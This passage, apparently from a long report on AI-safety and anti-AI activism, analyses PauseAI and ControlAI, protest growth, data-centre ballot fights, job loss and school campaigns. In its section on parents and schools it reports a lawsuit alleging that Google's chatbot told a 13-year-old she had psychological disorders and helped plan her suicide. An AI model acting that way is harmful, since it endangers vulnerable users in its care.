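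Maxime Fournes, who now leads PauseAI, was more than 80 per cent confident that ten times the resources could build a large and effective movement in under two years. Fournes was asking for donations, so the estimate should be discounted somewhat. But PauseAI did say that newcomers were arriving faster than it could take them in, and an extra organiser should help most in that situation. Money cannot create friendships between sympathisers, however, and opponents can easily question whether a movement that depends on a few large donors is genuine.

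Klandermans describes how a campaign can borrow a network from churches, unions or parties that already have members and ways of contacting them, instead of building one from nothing. Borrowing is quicker, as the British abolitionists and the nuclear freeze campaign both found. But the partner may use the campaign for its own purposes, or its leaders may pull out and take their members with them. PauseAI has mostly built its own network, which is slower, while Irreplaceable relies on partners such as unions.

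### Campaigning without a crowd

Some campaigns avoid most of these problems by needing very few participants. ControlAI's three staff won over more than 100 British parliamentarians. A legislator goes through much the same steps as a marcher, from hearing the argument to acting on it, but the House of Commons has only 650 members and a lobbyist can ask each of them in person.

PauseAI UK has also used this approach. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed its open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. By then, the group's largest protest had drawn fewer than 100 people. A few months later Google gave the government's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 3 Pro model before release, which it had not done with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The letter may have helped, but Google could have had other reasons. Legislators can also be hard to mobilise. Two MPs,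 one member of the House of Lords and four or five parliamentary staff attended PauseAI UK's screening in Parliament of a documentary about AI legislation.

Fournes and PauseAI colleagues argue that even an excellent briefing achieves little if no voters have raised the subject. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, had agreed with them in Brussels but asked for more public support. An Australian political staffer told a PauseAI volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI.

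One politician's request and one staffer's remark are thin evidence, and the request for more public support may just have been a polite way to end the meeting. Governments sometimes act on AI without much public pressure. Britain created its AI Security Institute in 2023, when hardly anyone was protesting. But that cost the industry very little, while a pause would cost it a great deal. It is difficult to think of a comparable restriction that legislators imposed on a powerful industry without either public pressure or a disaster. Lobbying by a few experts is therefore probably the more efficient way to win modest rules, but the campaigns may well need both lobbying and public pressure to win a pause. In that case, the more than 100 parliamentarians would be useful mainly once voters backed them.

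The comparison between ControlAI and PauseAI shows that an organisation can spend money on lobbying without first working out how to gather thousands of strangers in one place. It does not show that lobbying is cheap, because ControlAI's budget is about ten times PauseAI's.

### Do small protests grow?

People who worry about AI disagree about whether the small marches have been worth holding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed there with Elmore about whether small protests lead to big ones. Habryka had taken part in protests in Germany against restrictions on the internet and against Stuttgart 21, a plan to rebuild the main railway station in Habryka's home town. Habryka remembered heavy coverage in the news and on social media, followed by protests that were large almost from the start, grew for about a month and then shrank. Habryka therefore thought that a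 protest movement that has not grown much for many months is unlikely to start growing, and that starting early has little value. Habryka also thought small protests might do slight harm by getting people used to ignoring the subject.

Elmore replied that protests that seem to come from nowhere usually draw on years of earlier organising, in the same cause or a related one. The Women's March of January 2017 drew enormous crowds at its first attempt, but its coalition had a long history of smaller demonstrations. Elmore would have welcomed a large AI protest without smaller ones first, if somebody knew how to organise it. Another participant suggested that existing groups matter most when an incident suddenly attracts attention, as the German anti-nuclear movement did after Fukushima. Habryka accepted that big protests have cultural preconditions, but doubted that these are usually years of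 small protests.

The Stuttgart protests fit Elmore's account better than Habryka's. Opponents had been campaigning against the station plan since the 1990s. Their weekly Monday demonstrations began in autumn 2009 with a handful of people and grew to tens of thousands the following summer and autumn, as demolition of the old station approached and then began. Somebody who joined in August 2010 would have seen a huge protest but no sign of the years of campaigning before it. The internet protests fit Habryka's account better, because popular websites can send millions of people the same message in a day.

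PauseAI's London protests drew about the same number of people in November 2023 and May 2024, and the next one, in February 2025, was a disappointment. By Habryka's rule, an observer that month should have expected the protests to stay small, but they grew from a few dozen people to roughly 1,000 in under two years. This is the clearest evidence against the rule, though 1,000 people is still a small protest by most standards, and rising news coverage of AI could explain much of the growth. Pull the Plug's supporters also account for part of the jump in February 2026.

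The San Francisco protests give Habryka's view more support. Stop the AI Race was drawing a few hundred people by July 2026 without having spent years on tiny protests of its own. But Transformer reports that Trazzi, who leads the group, had earlier attended a small PauseAI protest, found it frustratingly brief, and concluded that pressuring a company meant coming back every day and being annoying. The small protest did not grow, but it helped Trazzi become an organiser who could do something bigger.

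Organising clearly makes some difference. Miller says turnout in London has always depended heavily on how much work went into a protest, and attributes the low turnout in February 2025 to having been too busy to prepare properly. The link between effort and turnout may partly exist because organisers are likely to work harder on a protest they already expect to be large.

In spring 2026 PauseAI UK said its protests were doubling in size about every seven months, though Miller accepted that this only roughly described a few uncertain counts. Growth from 300 people in February to 1,000 in November would be faster. But if protests doubled every seven months from there, London would not have a march of a million people until autumn 2032, and very few trends of this kind continue for ten doublings.

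Miller's hope for a crowd of that size therefore depends on an AI disaster that frightens millions of people while PauseAI is ready to invite them. One friendly critic put the chance of this forcing the government to act at about 0.5 per cent, by multiplying a 50 per cent chance that the growth continues, a 10 per cent chance of a big enough warning, and a 10 per cent chance that the government responds. Miller replied that the chance of a warning was more like 30 per cent, and that the government would then be fairly likely to respond. If "fairly likely" means 50 per cent, the overall chance becomes 7.5 per cent, 15 times as high. The two estimates differ only because Miller and the critic expect different things of disasters and governments, and AI protests so far provide almost no evidence about either.

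A disaster would also be the best test of the dispute between Habryka and Elmore. If cities with an active PauseAI chapter then had much larger protests than similar cities without one, the years of small protests would seem to have been worthwhile. If the crowds were the same size, Habryka would have been right that people turn out mainly because of the news. Researchers could make the comparison more convincing by choosing the pairs of cities now, before anybody knows where people will march.

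## People to whom AI already brings costs

On one weekend in July 2026, Americans held 142 protests against data centres, the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI systems. The protests took place in 42 states, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). The usual complaints were about land, noise, electricity and water, and had little to do with human extinction.

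People who live near a proposed data centre have a direct stake in AI, as do workers whose employers are buying AI tools and parents whose children use them at school. The burden of the military draft was personal, large and near, and it could be traced to a decision and removed by changing that decision. The table gives a rough judgement of how far these three newer burdens share those features.

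| | Data centre near home | Job lost to AI | AI in a child's classroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Falls on one town, though higher electricity bills can reach a whole state | Falls on one worker | Falls on one child |
| Large | Usually modest | Often very large | Unknown |
| Near | Construction may be months away | No known date | Already there |
| Traceable | A developer's application and a council's vote | Rarely | A school system's choice |
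| Removable | By a refusal or a ban | Mostly where a union can bargain | By turning the tools off |

Losing a career is by far the largest of these burdens for most people, yet it has led to far less protest than data centres have. This suggests that whether people protest may depend less on the size of a burden than on whether they can see who imposed it and how to get rid of it.

### How far local opposition has spread

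Most published figures on opposition to data centres come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. Fortune (2026) reported that Data Center Watch counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 by March 2026. By the summer there were 843, in every state except Hawaii. The table combines Data Center Watch's counts of projects that local opponents blocked or delayed.

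| Period | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 17 | $98 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The count includes both projects that opponents stopped and projects they delayed for a few months, and more than half of those in the first two rows were only delayed. WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) pointed out that developers were proposing many more data centres, so more towns had a project to oppose. The method also relies on public sources such as news reports and social media, so it may pick up more disputes as journalists take more interest.

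Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) called the rise a structural shift rather than a temporary spike. In the next quarter, the value of disrupted projects fell by about half and the number of groups hardly grew, which makes a structural shift less certain. But the average disputed project had shrunk from about $5 billion in the first two rows to less than $2 billion in the last two, which suggests that opposition had spread from a few very large developments to more ordinary ones.

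Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71 per cent of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, and 48 per cent of all Americans strongly opposed it. Only 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear power plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63 per cent since Gallup began asking in 2001. Asked why they opposed data centres, half of opponents mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Concerns about AI itself made up most of the rest.

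The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found only 49 per cent opposed to data centres in a survey that also ended in March. Differences in wording or answer options presumably explain much of the 22-point gap. By July, opposition in Annenberg's surveys had risen to 61 per cent, but the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 per cent.

### Upper Sandusky

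Upper Sandusky is a city of about 6,600 people in north-west Ohio. In June 2026 the local newspaper reported that Smartland Energy wanted to build a data centre, and a gas-fired power station to supply it, on 146 acres at the edge of the city. The project would cost about $900 million. Huffman writes in *Big Tech Wants a Data Center in My Rural Ohio Community* that the data centre might use 100,000 gallons of water a day, roughly as much as 2,000 people use at home. Smartland said the project would not strain the city's water supply or raise residents' electricity costs.

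Angela Huffman lives near the city and runs Farm Action, a national group that campaigns against corporate power in agriculture. A new soybean processing plant had already made residents worry about water and lorries. One resident posted the newspaper story on Facebook, where hundreds of people shared it, and Huffman contacted the resident. The two began organising, and their Facebook group grew to about 700 members, according to Tom's Guide's *A town of 6,600 people took on a $900 million AI data*. Members attended public meetings and requested city records, though many were uncomfortable speaking in public because it might cause tension with neighbours.

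Smartland withdrew its zoning request but kept trying to win local support. On 6 July the city council unanimously approved a six-month moratorium, half as long as residents had asked for. Residents used the time to draft an amendment to the city's charter that would ban data centres drawing more than 25 megawatts. Lawyers from Conserve Ohio, a statewide campaign, helped them.

The organisers believed they needed 155 valid signatures to put the amendment on the ballot, and on 3 August they submitted 301. Officials accepted 192, but the charter turned out to require 212, so residents collected more in the hours that remained and finished with 229. On 3 November the ban passed by 1,893 votes to 568. Two days later Smartland said it respected the result, according to Evans (2026), in *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot*.

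The free-rider problem was much weaker here than in a national campaign. The petition succeeded by 17 signatures, so anyone who had collected 18 valid ones could say that it would have failed without them, whereas a marcher in London can't say anything similar. The campaign also had little persuading to do. Huffman told Evans that people already knew and worried about data centres, and that the difficulty was reaching people in time.

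But the local revolt had help from an experienced campaigner and from lawyers with a model amendment, so it was not purely spontaneous. McCarthy and Zald's theory of movements would predict such help. A town with the same worries but without that help might have missed the deadline.

### The ballot measures of November 2026

Ballotpedia counted 41 data centre measures on the ballot in 10 states on 3 November. Voters sided against the industry on every measure except the one in Harwood, North Dakota (population 940), where they rejected an extra review of industrial projects, according to Talking Points Memo's *Americans Brought Their Righteous Anger Toward Big Tech Oligarchs and Data Centers*. Other trackers counted up to 47 measures, with much the same results. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) put the overall vote against data centres at 77 per cent.

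Not all of these measures were bans. Voters in Oxford County, Maine, approved a 180-day moratorium, and voters in Perry, Ohio, required data centres that accept tax incentives to put up a bond in case the promised tax revenue did not arrive. A Kansas measure banned for ten years any data centre using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). In Cumberland County, New Jersey, voters only indicated whether they supported data centres in one township.

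Commissioners in Piqua, Ohio, approved a $1 billion data centre for Meta through an emergency vote, which let them skip two of the usual three readings, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). A year later, voters banned large data centres and removed three commissioners from office, including the mayor.

Local ballots are unusually easy for a small group to use. In Trenton, Ohio, residents had 336 valid signatures for a proposed data-center ban and argued that they needed 128, about a tenth of the number of people who had voted in the city the previous November. Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026) reported that the city council kept the ban off the ballot until the state's supreme court ordered a vote. The ban passed with about 80 per cent. Campaigners for a national pause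 have no equivalent, because the United States doesn't hold national referendums.

Most of the states where towns voted on data centres require a petition or some other show of support before a measure can go on the ballot, so the votes mostly took place where opponents had already organised. The 40 victories therefore do not show that 40 out of 41 American towns would fight a data centre. But 77 per cent voted against data centres, only slightly more than the 71 per cent who told Gallup they opposed one nearby, so the towns that voted may have differed from others mainly in having organisers.

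It is less clear that data centres decided other races. In a poll by the broadcaster CNBC, 56 per cent of midterm voters called them a crucial or major factor in their choice, but people readily say an issue matters when a pollster names it. In September, *Briefing 09/24/2026* from Data Center Watch (2026) had found limited evidence that the issue consistently determined election results.

Some places have acted before anyone proposed a data centre there. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighbouring communities, and Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one lasting until 2031 because of its limited water supply. These cases are encouraging for campaigns against a future danger because they show that people don't always wait until they are harmed. But these people could see what was happening in the next town, and a community gives up very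 little by adopting a moratorium when nobody has yet offered it jobs or tax revenue.

### The communities that did not fight

The sociologists Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet found that nearby threats with obvious remedies don't reliably produce movements like the one in Ohio. Their *Putting Social Movements in their Place* (2012) argues that researchers exaggerate how common movements are because they mostly study successful ones.

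McAdam and Boudet chose 20 communities to study because of the threat they faced. In each, companies had proposed a large energy project risky enough to need a formal federal environmental review. McAdam recalls in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?* that only one of the 20 produced a movement, which was short-lived and tame. That community accounted for 24 of the 28 protests. In almost a third of the communities, people came to see the project as a welcome source of jobs.

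McAdam concludes that an objective threat does not predict protest well. People also need to agree that it is a threat, and they usually need an existing group, such as a church or union, that they can use to organise. McAdam cites an experiment by William Gamson and colleagues in which the organisers of a paid discussion pressed people to make statements that would help an oil company in a legal dispute. The manipulation became obvious, but slightly fewer than half of the 33 groups resisted. Most of the groups were made up of strangers with no shared identity to build on, which made resistance harder.

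The same caution applies to data centres. Ohio had more than 200 projects planned or under construction, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), but only 18 communities voted on whether to limit them. Some other communities fought projects through council meetings or lawsuits, and some places have several projects, so the rate of resistance is higher than one in ten, though it could still be well below half.

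Opposition to data centres seems more common than opposition to energy projects was 15 years ago. Part of the difference is that Data Center Watch counts groups, while McAdam and Boudet were looking for movements. Towns can also now copy one another's petitions and legal arguments. To measure the change, researchers would need to start with a list of every proposed data centre, including those nobody opposed.

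### Jobs and machines

In the 1820s many English farm labourers earned much of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain out of the harvested crop by hand. Farmers were starting to buy machines that did it faster. In the late summer of 1830 labourers in Kent began smashing the machines, and riots soon spread across much of southern and eastern England. Threatening letters were signed in the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing.

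Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, in *Rage against the Machines* (2020), used old newspaper advertisements to identify parishes with threshing machines. Riots were about twice as common there as elsewhere. Farmers might have bought machines mostly in places that were restless for other reasons, so Caprettini and Voth also looked at soil. Heavy soils suited wheat, the crop the early machines threshed best, and parishes with more heavy soil had more machines and more riots. This supports the view that the machines helped cause the unrest, though wheat-growing areas may have differed in other ways.

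Losing work to machines led to less unrest where labourers could find other work, and to more where enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, had already made them poorer.

Threshing machines had nearly all the features of a stake that mobilises people. Everyone knew the farmer who had bought the machine, it stood in a barn, and a few men with hammers could break it in an evening. The state hanged 19 rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia. But the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé argued in *Captain Swing* (1969) that farmers in the affected counties were slow to bring the machines back.

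A copywriter who loses work to an AI system has nothing comparable to attack. The model may run in another state, and the employer may be one of thousands that subscribe to it. Like Hunter Glenn, the copywriter may also be unsure whether AI was the reason.

The 2023 Hollywood strikes show how a union can make such a threat easier to fight. The Writers Guild of America, with about 11,500 members, struck from May to September. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, with about 160,000, struck from July to November. Pay from streaming was a central issue in both strikes, but the unions also wanted limits on AI. The writers won rules that studios cannot require them to use AI and must tell them if material they receive came from AI. The actors won rules on consent and payment when studios make digital copies of them.

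ChatGPT was only five months old when the writers walked out, and few of them can have lost work to it. They were mostly acting against an expected harm, as the AI campaigns ask people to do. But their contract was expiring, which gave them a deadline, and the companies that could grant their demands were already negotiating with them. The union could also discipline members who kept working, which is one of Olson's answers to free riding. Writers starting from nothing could not have arranged all this in a few months.

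American dockworkers had similar advantages. In October 2024 they closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in a dispute over pay and automation, and their next contract limited the machinery that employers could introduce.

Most workers are less well placed. In 2024 about 10 per cent of American employees belonged to a union, and only about 6 per cent of those in the private sector did. Many copywriters, programmers and customer service workers whose jobs AI could do have no union, so they would have to build an organisation before they could act through one.

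Job loss also tends to be gradual. A company may freeze recruitment, let staff leave without replacing them and give freelancers fewer assignments, so workers have no obvious moment to strike. The people who lose most may be applicants the company never hires. They cannot strike, do not know one another and usually never learn why they were rejected. Workers who are made redundant also leave the workplace where they might have organised with colleagues.

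Even people who still have jobs can't be sure that AI will take those jobs. All this helps explain why many people worry about AI's effect on work but few protest about it.

Better information alone does not seem to change this. Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019) reports three survey experiments in which American workers learned about automation's current and possible future effects on jobs. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Anil Menon and Zhang later told Americans that experts expected transformative AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Even the short timelines did little to increase support for retraining or a universal basic income.

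These experiments measured opinions about policy shortly after people had read a few paragraphs, so they can't show what someone would do after being laid off. Most of the policies were also meant to cushion job losses rather than prevent them. A worker might be unmoved by a basic income and still support a rule against replacing staff with AI. But the results do count against the idea that workers would demand political action if they knew job losses were coming.

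### Parents and schools

In November 2026, just over a week after the elections, parents, pupils and teachers protested outside Google's New York headquarters against the company's AI tools in schools. Mother Jones reported rallies in six other cities on the same day. An alliance of parents' groups organised the protests. Young children drew pictures while their parents held up signs.

Parents had different complaints. At the rally in Boulder, Colorado, one said she did not want her children to be guinea pigs, according to CBS News' *Boulder parents join national protest against AI, tech in education*. Another asked the school district for her son's records and found that he had watched 39 hours of YouTube at school in six months, a complaint about laptops more than AI. In New York, a parent tested her children's school accounts and found that they still gave access to Google's chatbot on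 some devices.

A lawsuit gave the protests a more frightening example. It alleges that Google's chatbot, on a school-issued laptop, told a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina that she had severe psychological disorders and helped her plan her suicide over several months. Her parents intervened after the school alerted them. Google said it took the allegations very seriously. Few parents at the rallies can have experienced anything like this, but all of them could imagine it happening to a child they knew.

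New York City has introduced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for many elementary and middle school pupils. A coalition of parents there wants a two-year pause in all the city's state schools so that researchers can assess what role the technology should have. Los Angeles has also widely restricted pupils' access to generative AI on school devices.

On election day Google announced that it would turn off its AI tools for schools unless administrators turned them on. The rallies came afterwards, so they cannot have caused this decision, though earlier complaints from parents may have contributed. Google counts its ordinary search engine among the tools, so schools that kept AI off would also lose search.

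Schools have several advantages for campaigners. Parents know which school their child attends and who runs it. They already meet at the gates, so they don't have to build a network of strangers. The remedy can be as simple as changing a setting, and most parents would notice the difference within days. New York is harder than most places because the mayor controls a system with about 900,000 pupils. An elected member of its education board told Mother Jones that schools should have more freedom to decide for themselves.

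A very small local dispute over AI can draw a sizeable crowd. WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* reports that nearly 200 pupils walked out of an arts school in New Haven, Connecticut, after the school used AI to make a poster celebrating one of them. About as many people marched in San Francisco in March to demand a pause on frontier AI. The pupils were already in the building and risked at most an absence mark, so the comparison is little help in judging which issue people care about more, but it does show how much turnout depends on people already being in one place.

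### What these campaigns win

Opponents of data centres have stopped or delayed many projects, but the industry has kept growing. CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026) reported that the capacity of American data centres under construction rose by 48 per cent between December 2025 and June 2026. An industry analyst expected developers facing restrictions in Ohio to move some of their projects elsewhere. Construction might have grown even faster without opposition, but opponents do not appear close to halting it.

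Formal bans seem to have had an even smaller effect. More than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. Tom's Hardware expected 38 gigawatts to come online by 2027. Data Center Watch's much higher count of disrupted projects presumably includes many that developers withdrew or councils held up without a ban.

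New restrictions also often don't apply to existing projects. WCPO's *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts* reports that Trenton's ban passed overwhelmingly, but the developer Prologis says it does not cover the data centre it is already building there. A co-founder of Conserve Ohio disputes this because work has not gone beyond preparing the site, and Ohio's courts have not settled when a project this large becomes exempt from new rules. In Urbana, another Ohio city that voted for a ban, a developer had already sued and offered $50 million to settle. If the city continues to fight the lawsuit and loses, it could owe more than $100 million.

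Restrictions on new data centres may even benefit companies that already have permission for theirs. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that these restrictions reduce competition for existing sites and could let their owners charge higher rents.

A local ban on data centres can keep noise and heavy water use out of a town, but it gives less protection against rising electricity bills. If the developer builds in the next county, both places may still draw on the same grid. Residents worried mainly about their bills therefore need state rules on who pays for new power stations and lines, which are harder to win than a local vote.

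Local opposition to data centres could slow frontier AI if it spread widely enough, because training the most capable models takes enormous computing power. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban in early 2026, and Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment that would ban large data centres statewide. But a developer needs only one willing community, and can look for it in another state or country. Many of the new limits also apply only to sites of 25 megawatts or more, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while their largest ones face delays.

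The victories in Hollywood and in schools affect frontier development even less. A studio's contract with its writers doesn't restrict what OpenAI may train, and Google can turn off a chatbot in every New York classroom while building a more powerful one. The victories still benefit the people who won them, for example by giving actors control over digital copies of their own faces, which a pause on new models would not do.

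Many of these campaigners do not want a pause. Huffman told Evans that she does not oppose AI, and that there would have been less opposition if developers had dealt with communities more fairly from the start. Several large data centre companies seem to have reached the same conclusion. The day after the elections, their industry group published a pledge to be open about their plans, invest in local communities and avoid straining power and water supplies. If the companies keep this pledge, they may find it easier to build data centres.

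## Joining everyday grievances to a demand for a pause

Opponents of data centres can fill a town meeting and win a ballot, but their victories barely slow the companies that train frontier AI. A pause would slow those companies, but its campaigners have few people to march for it. Some organisers therefore want people with present grievances to join pause campaigners in a coalition, behind a pause demand broad enough for everyone to share. Groups tried this in London in February 2026 and across the United States that October.

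### London, February 2026

PauseAI organised the 28 February march with Pull the Plug, some smaller groups and Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies. According to PauseAI's press release, Pull the Plug concentrates on the harm existing AI products do to society and on democratic oversight of them. Its spokesperson complained that politicians were giving AI the power to change people's lives and hurt children without giving the public a say. In the release, PauseAI presented its own demand, that chief executives publicly support a pause, as the demand of the whole march.

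Both partners said openly that their alliance joined people who disagreed. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the crowd outside Google DeepMind that the groups had different concerns but had all concluded that AI should slow down. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Pull the Plug, told Transformer that campaigners did not have to choose between the harms AI was already causing and less likely but very serious ones, and that the two sides needed to come together to have an impact.

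Marchers often brought up data centres and their use of water. Several thought people mostly used AI for frivolous things such as making memes, and doubted that its benefits outweighed its harms. A musician called Andy wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses. This would be stricter than a pause in that it would cover existing systems, but it would not by itself stop a company from training a more powerful one. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, did worry about extinction, though he doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe. One speaker, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI.

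The people Transformer's reporter asked had not been following Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had dominated AI news all week. The march had evidently reached people who don't keep up with the industry, which is a large part of a coalition's purpose.

It is unclear how many of them PauseAI could have reached alone. One marcher estimated from online sign-ups that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by about three to one, but PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, thought PauseAI had brought more than half the crowd. If the marcher was right, PauseAI brought about 75 of the 300 people, the same number as came to its own protest the previous June, so all the growth came from its partners. If Miller was right, PauseAI had at least doubled its turnout.

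### The October walkout

A much broader coalition backed the walkout on 20 October. Irreplaceable listed 18 partners at first and 22 later. Most of them exist mainly for other causes, including Women's March, the environmental group Food & Water Watch and National Nurses United, the country's largest union of registered nurses. Stop the AI Race was also a partner.

Irreplaceable's appeal tried to include everyone. It quoted researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who thought AI might kill everybody, then accused the industry of already destroying jobs, harming the climate and spying on communities. On its home page, Irreplaceable sums up its aims as "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", of which only the slowdown is explicitly about existential risk.

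The table compares what people at four sites asked for or worried about, as reported by WTXL, Denver7 and Boston 25 News (2026), with what a pause on training frontier models would do for them. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Site | Local concerns | What a pause would do |
|---|---|---|
| Florida A&M University | Surveillance, and software that rejects job applicants | Little, because existing systems would stay in use |
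| Denver | A statewide moratorium and limits on data centres | Reduce the need for new data centres, though existing models would still need computers |
| Colorado School of Mines, in Golden | Cheating, climate change and the loss of coding jobs | Stop new models from taking over more coding, but not stop students from cheating with current ones |
| Boston | Teachers instead of educational technology, and more public oversight | Little in classrooms |

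A pause helps most of these people only by preventing something worse. That is worth a good deal to a computing student who expects the next model to program better than the last, but much less to someone a hiring program has already rejected.

Some local organisers still made the national demand. John Henry Williams, who organised the Denver rally, called for a freeze on AI as well as limits on data centres, and an organiser in Boston called for a freeze on AI development. Most local reports also mentioned the demand. Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* misstated it in the headline but gave it correctly a paragraph later.

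The coalition was less successful at getting people to turn out. Irreplaceable had been recruiting student leaders for walkouts at more than 100 colleges, but by the day of the walkout it expected only a little over 50 sites. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at one New York campus, and about two dozen people protested in San Francisco. Getting union members to leave work on a Tuesday is much harder than adding the union's name to a web page. Irreplaceable had also launched less than eight weeks earlier, so more preparation might have increased turnout.

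### The case for a coalition

Alex McCoy, who works on coalitions with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, argues that persuasion alone will never give AI safety campaigners enough power to match the industry's money and political influence, so they need allies with power of their own. He also thinks the people AI is already hurting will fight hardest. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he calls job losses, surveillance and data centres "symptoms" of a problem that also worries pause campaigners, the enormous and unaccountable power that billionaire investors and executives are gaining. People with these grievances and pause campaigners therefore have the same opponents, even when they fear different things.

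McCoy's job is to build such coalitions, so he is not neutral. But Humans First shows that the anger crosses party lines. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a former leader of the conservative Tea Party movement. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* reported that the group was planning rallies against data centres in five states and was allied with progressive AI safety advocates.

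Some remedies also overlap. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban the construction of data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. The ban would please people who live near proposed sites and would probably slow frontier training. The bill also includes a provision on catastrophic risk that few people worried about data-centre noise would have thought to ask for. The discussion of *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* points out that the bill would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws to protect humanity from existential risks.

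John Sherman, who makes videos about AI risk, sees everyday worries about AI as ways to lead people to the main one. He says campaigners should seek out people worried about their children or about data centres. An office worker who dislikes taking instructions from software may have little trouble imagining software that nobody can overrule.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement holds very different groups together because they all want to slow and reverse warming. She was unsure whether AI groups could agree on a comparable goal, but thought regular meetings might help. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, says anyone may join the group for any reason, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. This rule keeps the demand clear, but it excludes people such as a teacher who wants chatbots out of the classroom and has no opinion about frontier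 training.

### Whether people move from one cause to another

The coalition strategy depends partly on people who join over one issue staying for another, and there is little good evidence on whether they do. Hunter Glenn, the copywriter who lost his job, may be someone who did. By September he was an organiser of Stop the AI Race and said he feared that runaway AI could threaten human survival, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). He may, however, have had this fear before he lost his job.

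Several experienced climate campaigners have also moved to AI. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, now runs Humans in Control (2026), which wants an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. McCarthy and Zald would expect such moves from conscience constituents, but they offer little evidence about a resident who turned up because of the water supply.

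Activism has spread in this way before, at least after an intense experience. Mario Savio volunteered in Freedom Summer and was leading the Free Speech Movement at Berkeley by that autumn. Signing a petition about a data centre is much less likely to change somebody's life.

The Annenberg surveys give some reason to doubt that opposing a data centre regularly leads people to worry about AI in general. If it did, the share of Americans who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI should probably have risen along with opposition to data centres, but it didn't. However, that share was already high, and people could have come to care more about regulation without changing their answer.

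The influence might instead run the other way. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes disputes over land use as a proxy for wider anxiety about what AI will do to jobs and daily life. That is probably true of some opponents, but those who spoke to Gallup mentioned water and energy far more often than AI itself. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, welcome the local campaigns but worry that they distract from the growing power and wealth of AI companies. (This Sanders is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.)

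Humans in Control may eventually provide better evidence. It talks about jobs, data centres, scams and child safety alongside catastrophic risk, and trains volunteers to recruit others. The group says it is too early to tell whether the volunteers will stay and build teams of their own. A campaign could test the idea more directly by inviting a random half of a data centre group's mailing list to a talk about frontier AI, then a few months later asking everyone on the list to sign a petition for a pause.

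### Leicht's argument against a popular movement

In September 2025 the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would probably do AI safety more harm than good. He expected organisers to rely on people worried about jobs, inequality or the environment, because complicated arguments about losing control of AI had not attracted a mass following. He thought the organisers would then have to campaign on very simple claims.

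Leicht thought this would be a problem because useful AI policies keep changing. A movement formed around stopping at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, or around regulating training runs above 10^25 calculations, would by then have been demanding something unworkable. A small group of experts can change its mind fairly easily, but people who have marched for a policy may feel betrayed when their leaders drop it. He compared this to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one policy but could not transfer their support to another.

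Supporters also need to see whether they are making progress. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone can see how many people die on the roads. The risk of extinction has no such count. Some apparent victories might even be harmful, for example if companies stopped releasing their most advanced models but kept using them internally.

If leaders cannot offer supporters a clear task or a sign of progress, Leicht expects more popular ideas to take over, such as general hostility to technology companies. Politicians could then satisfy a vague demand for AI regulation with rules that do little about catastrophic risk.

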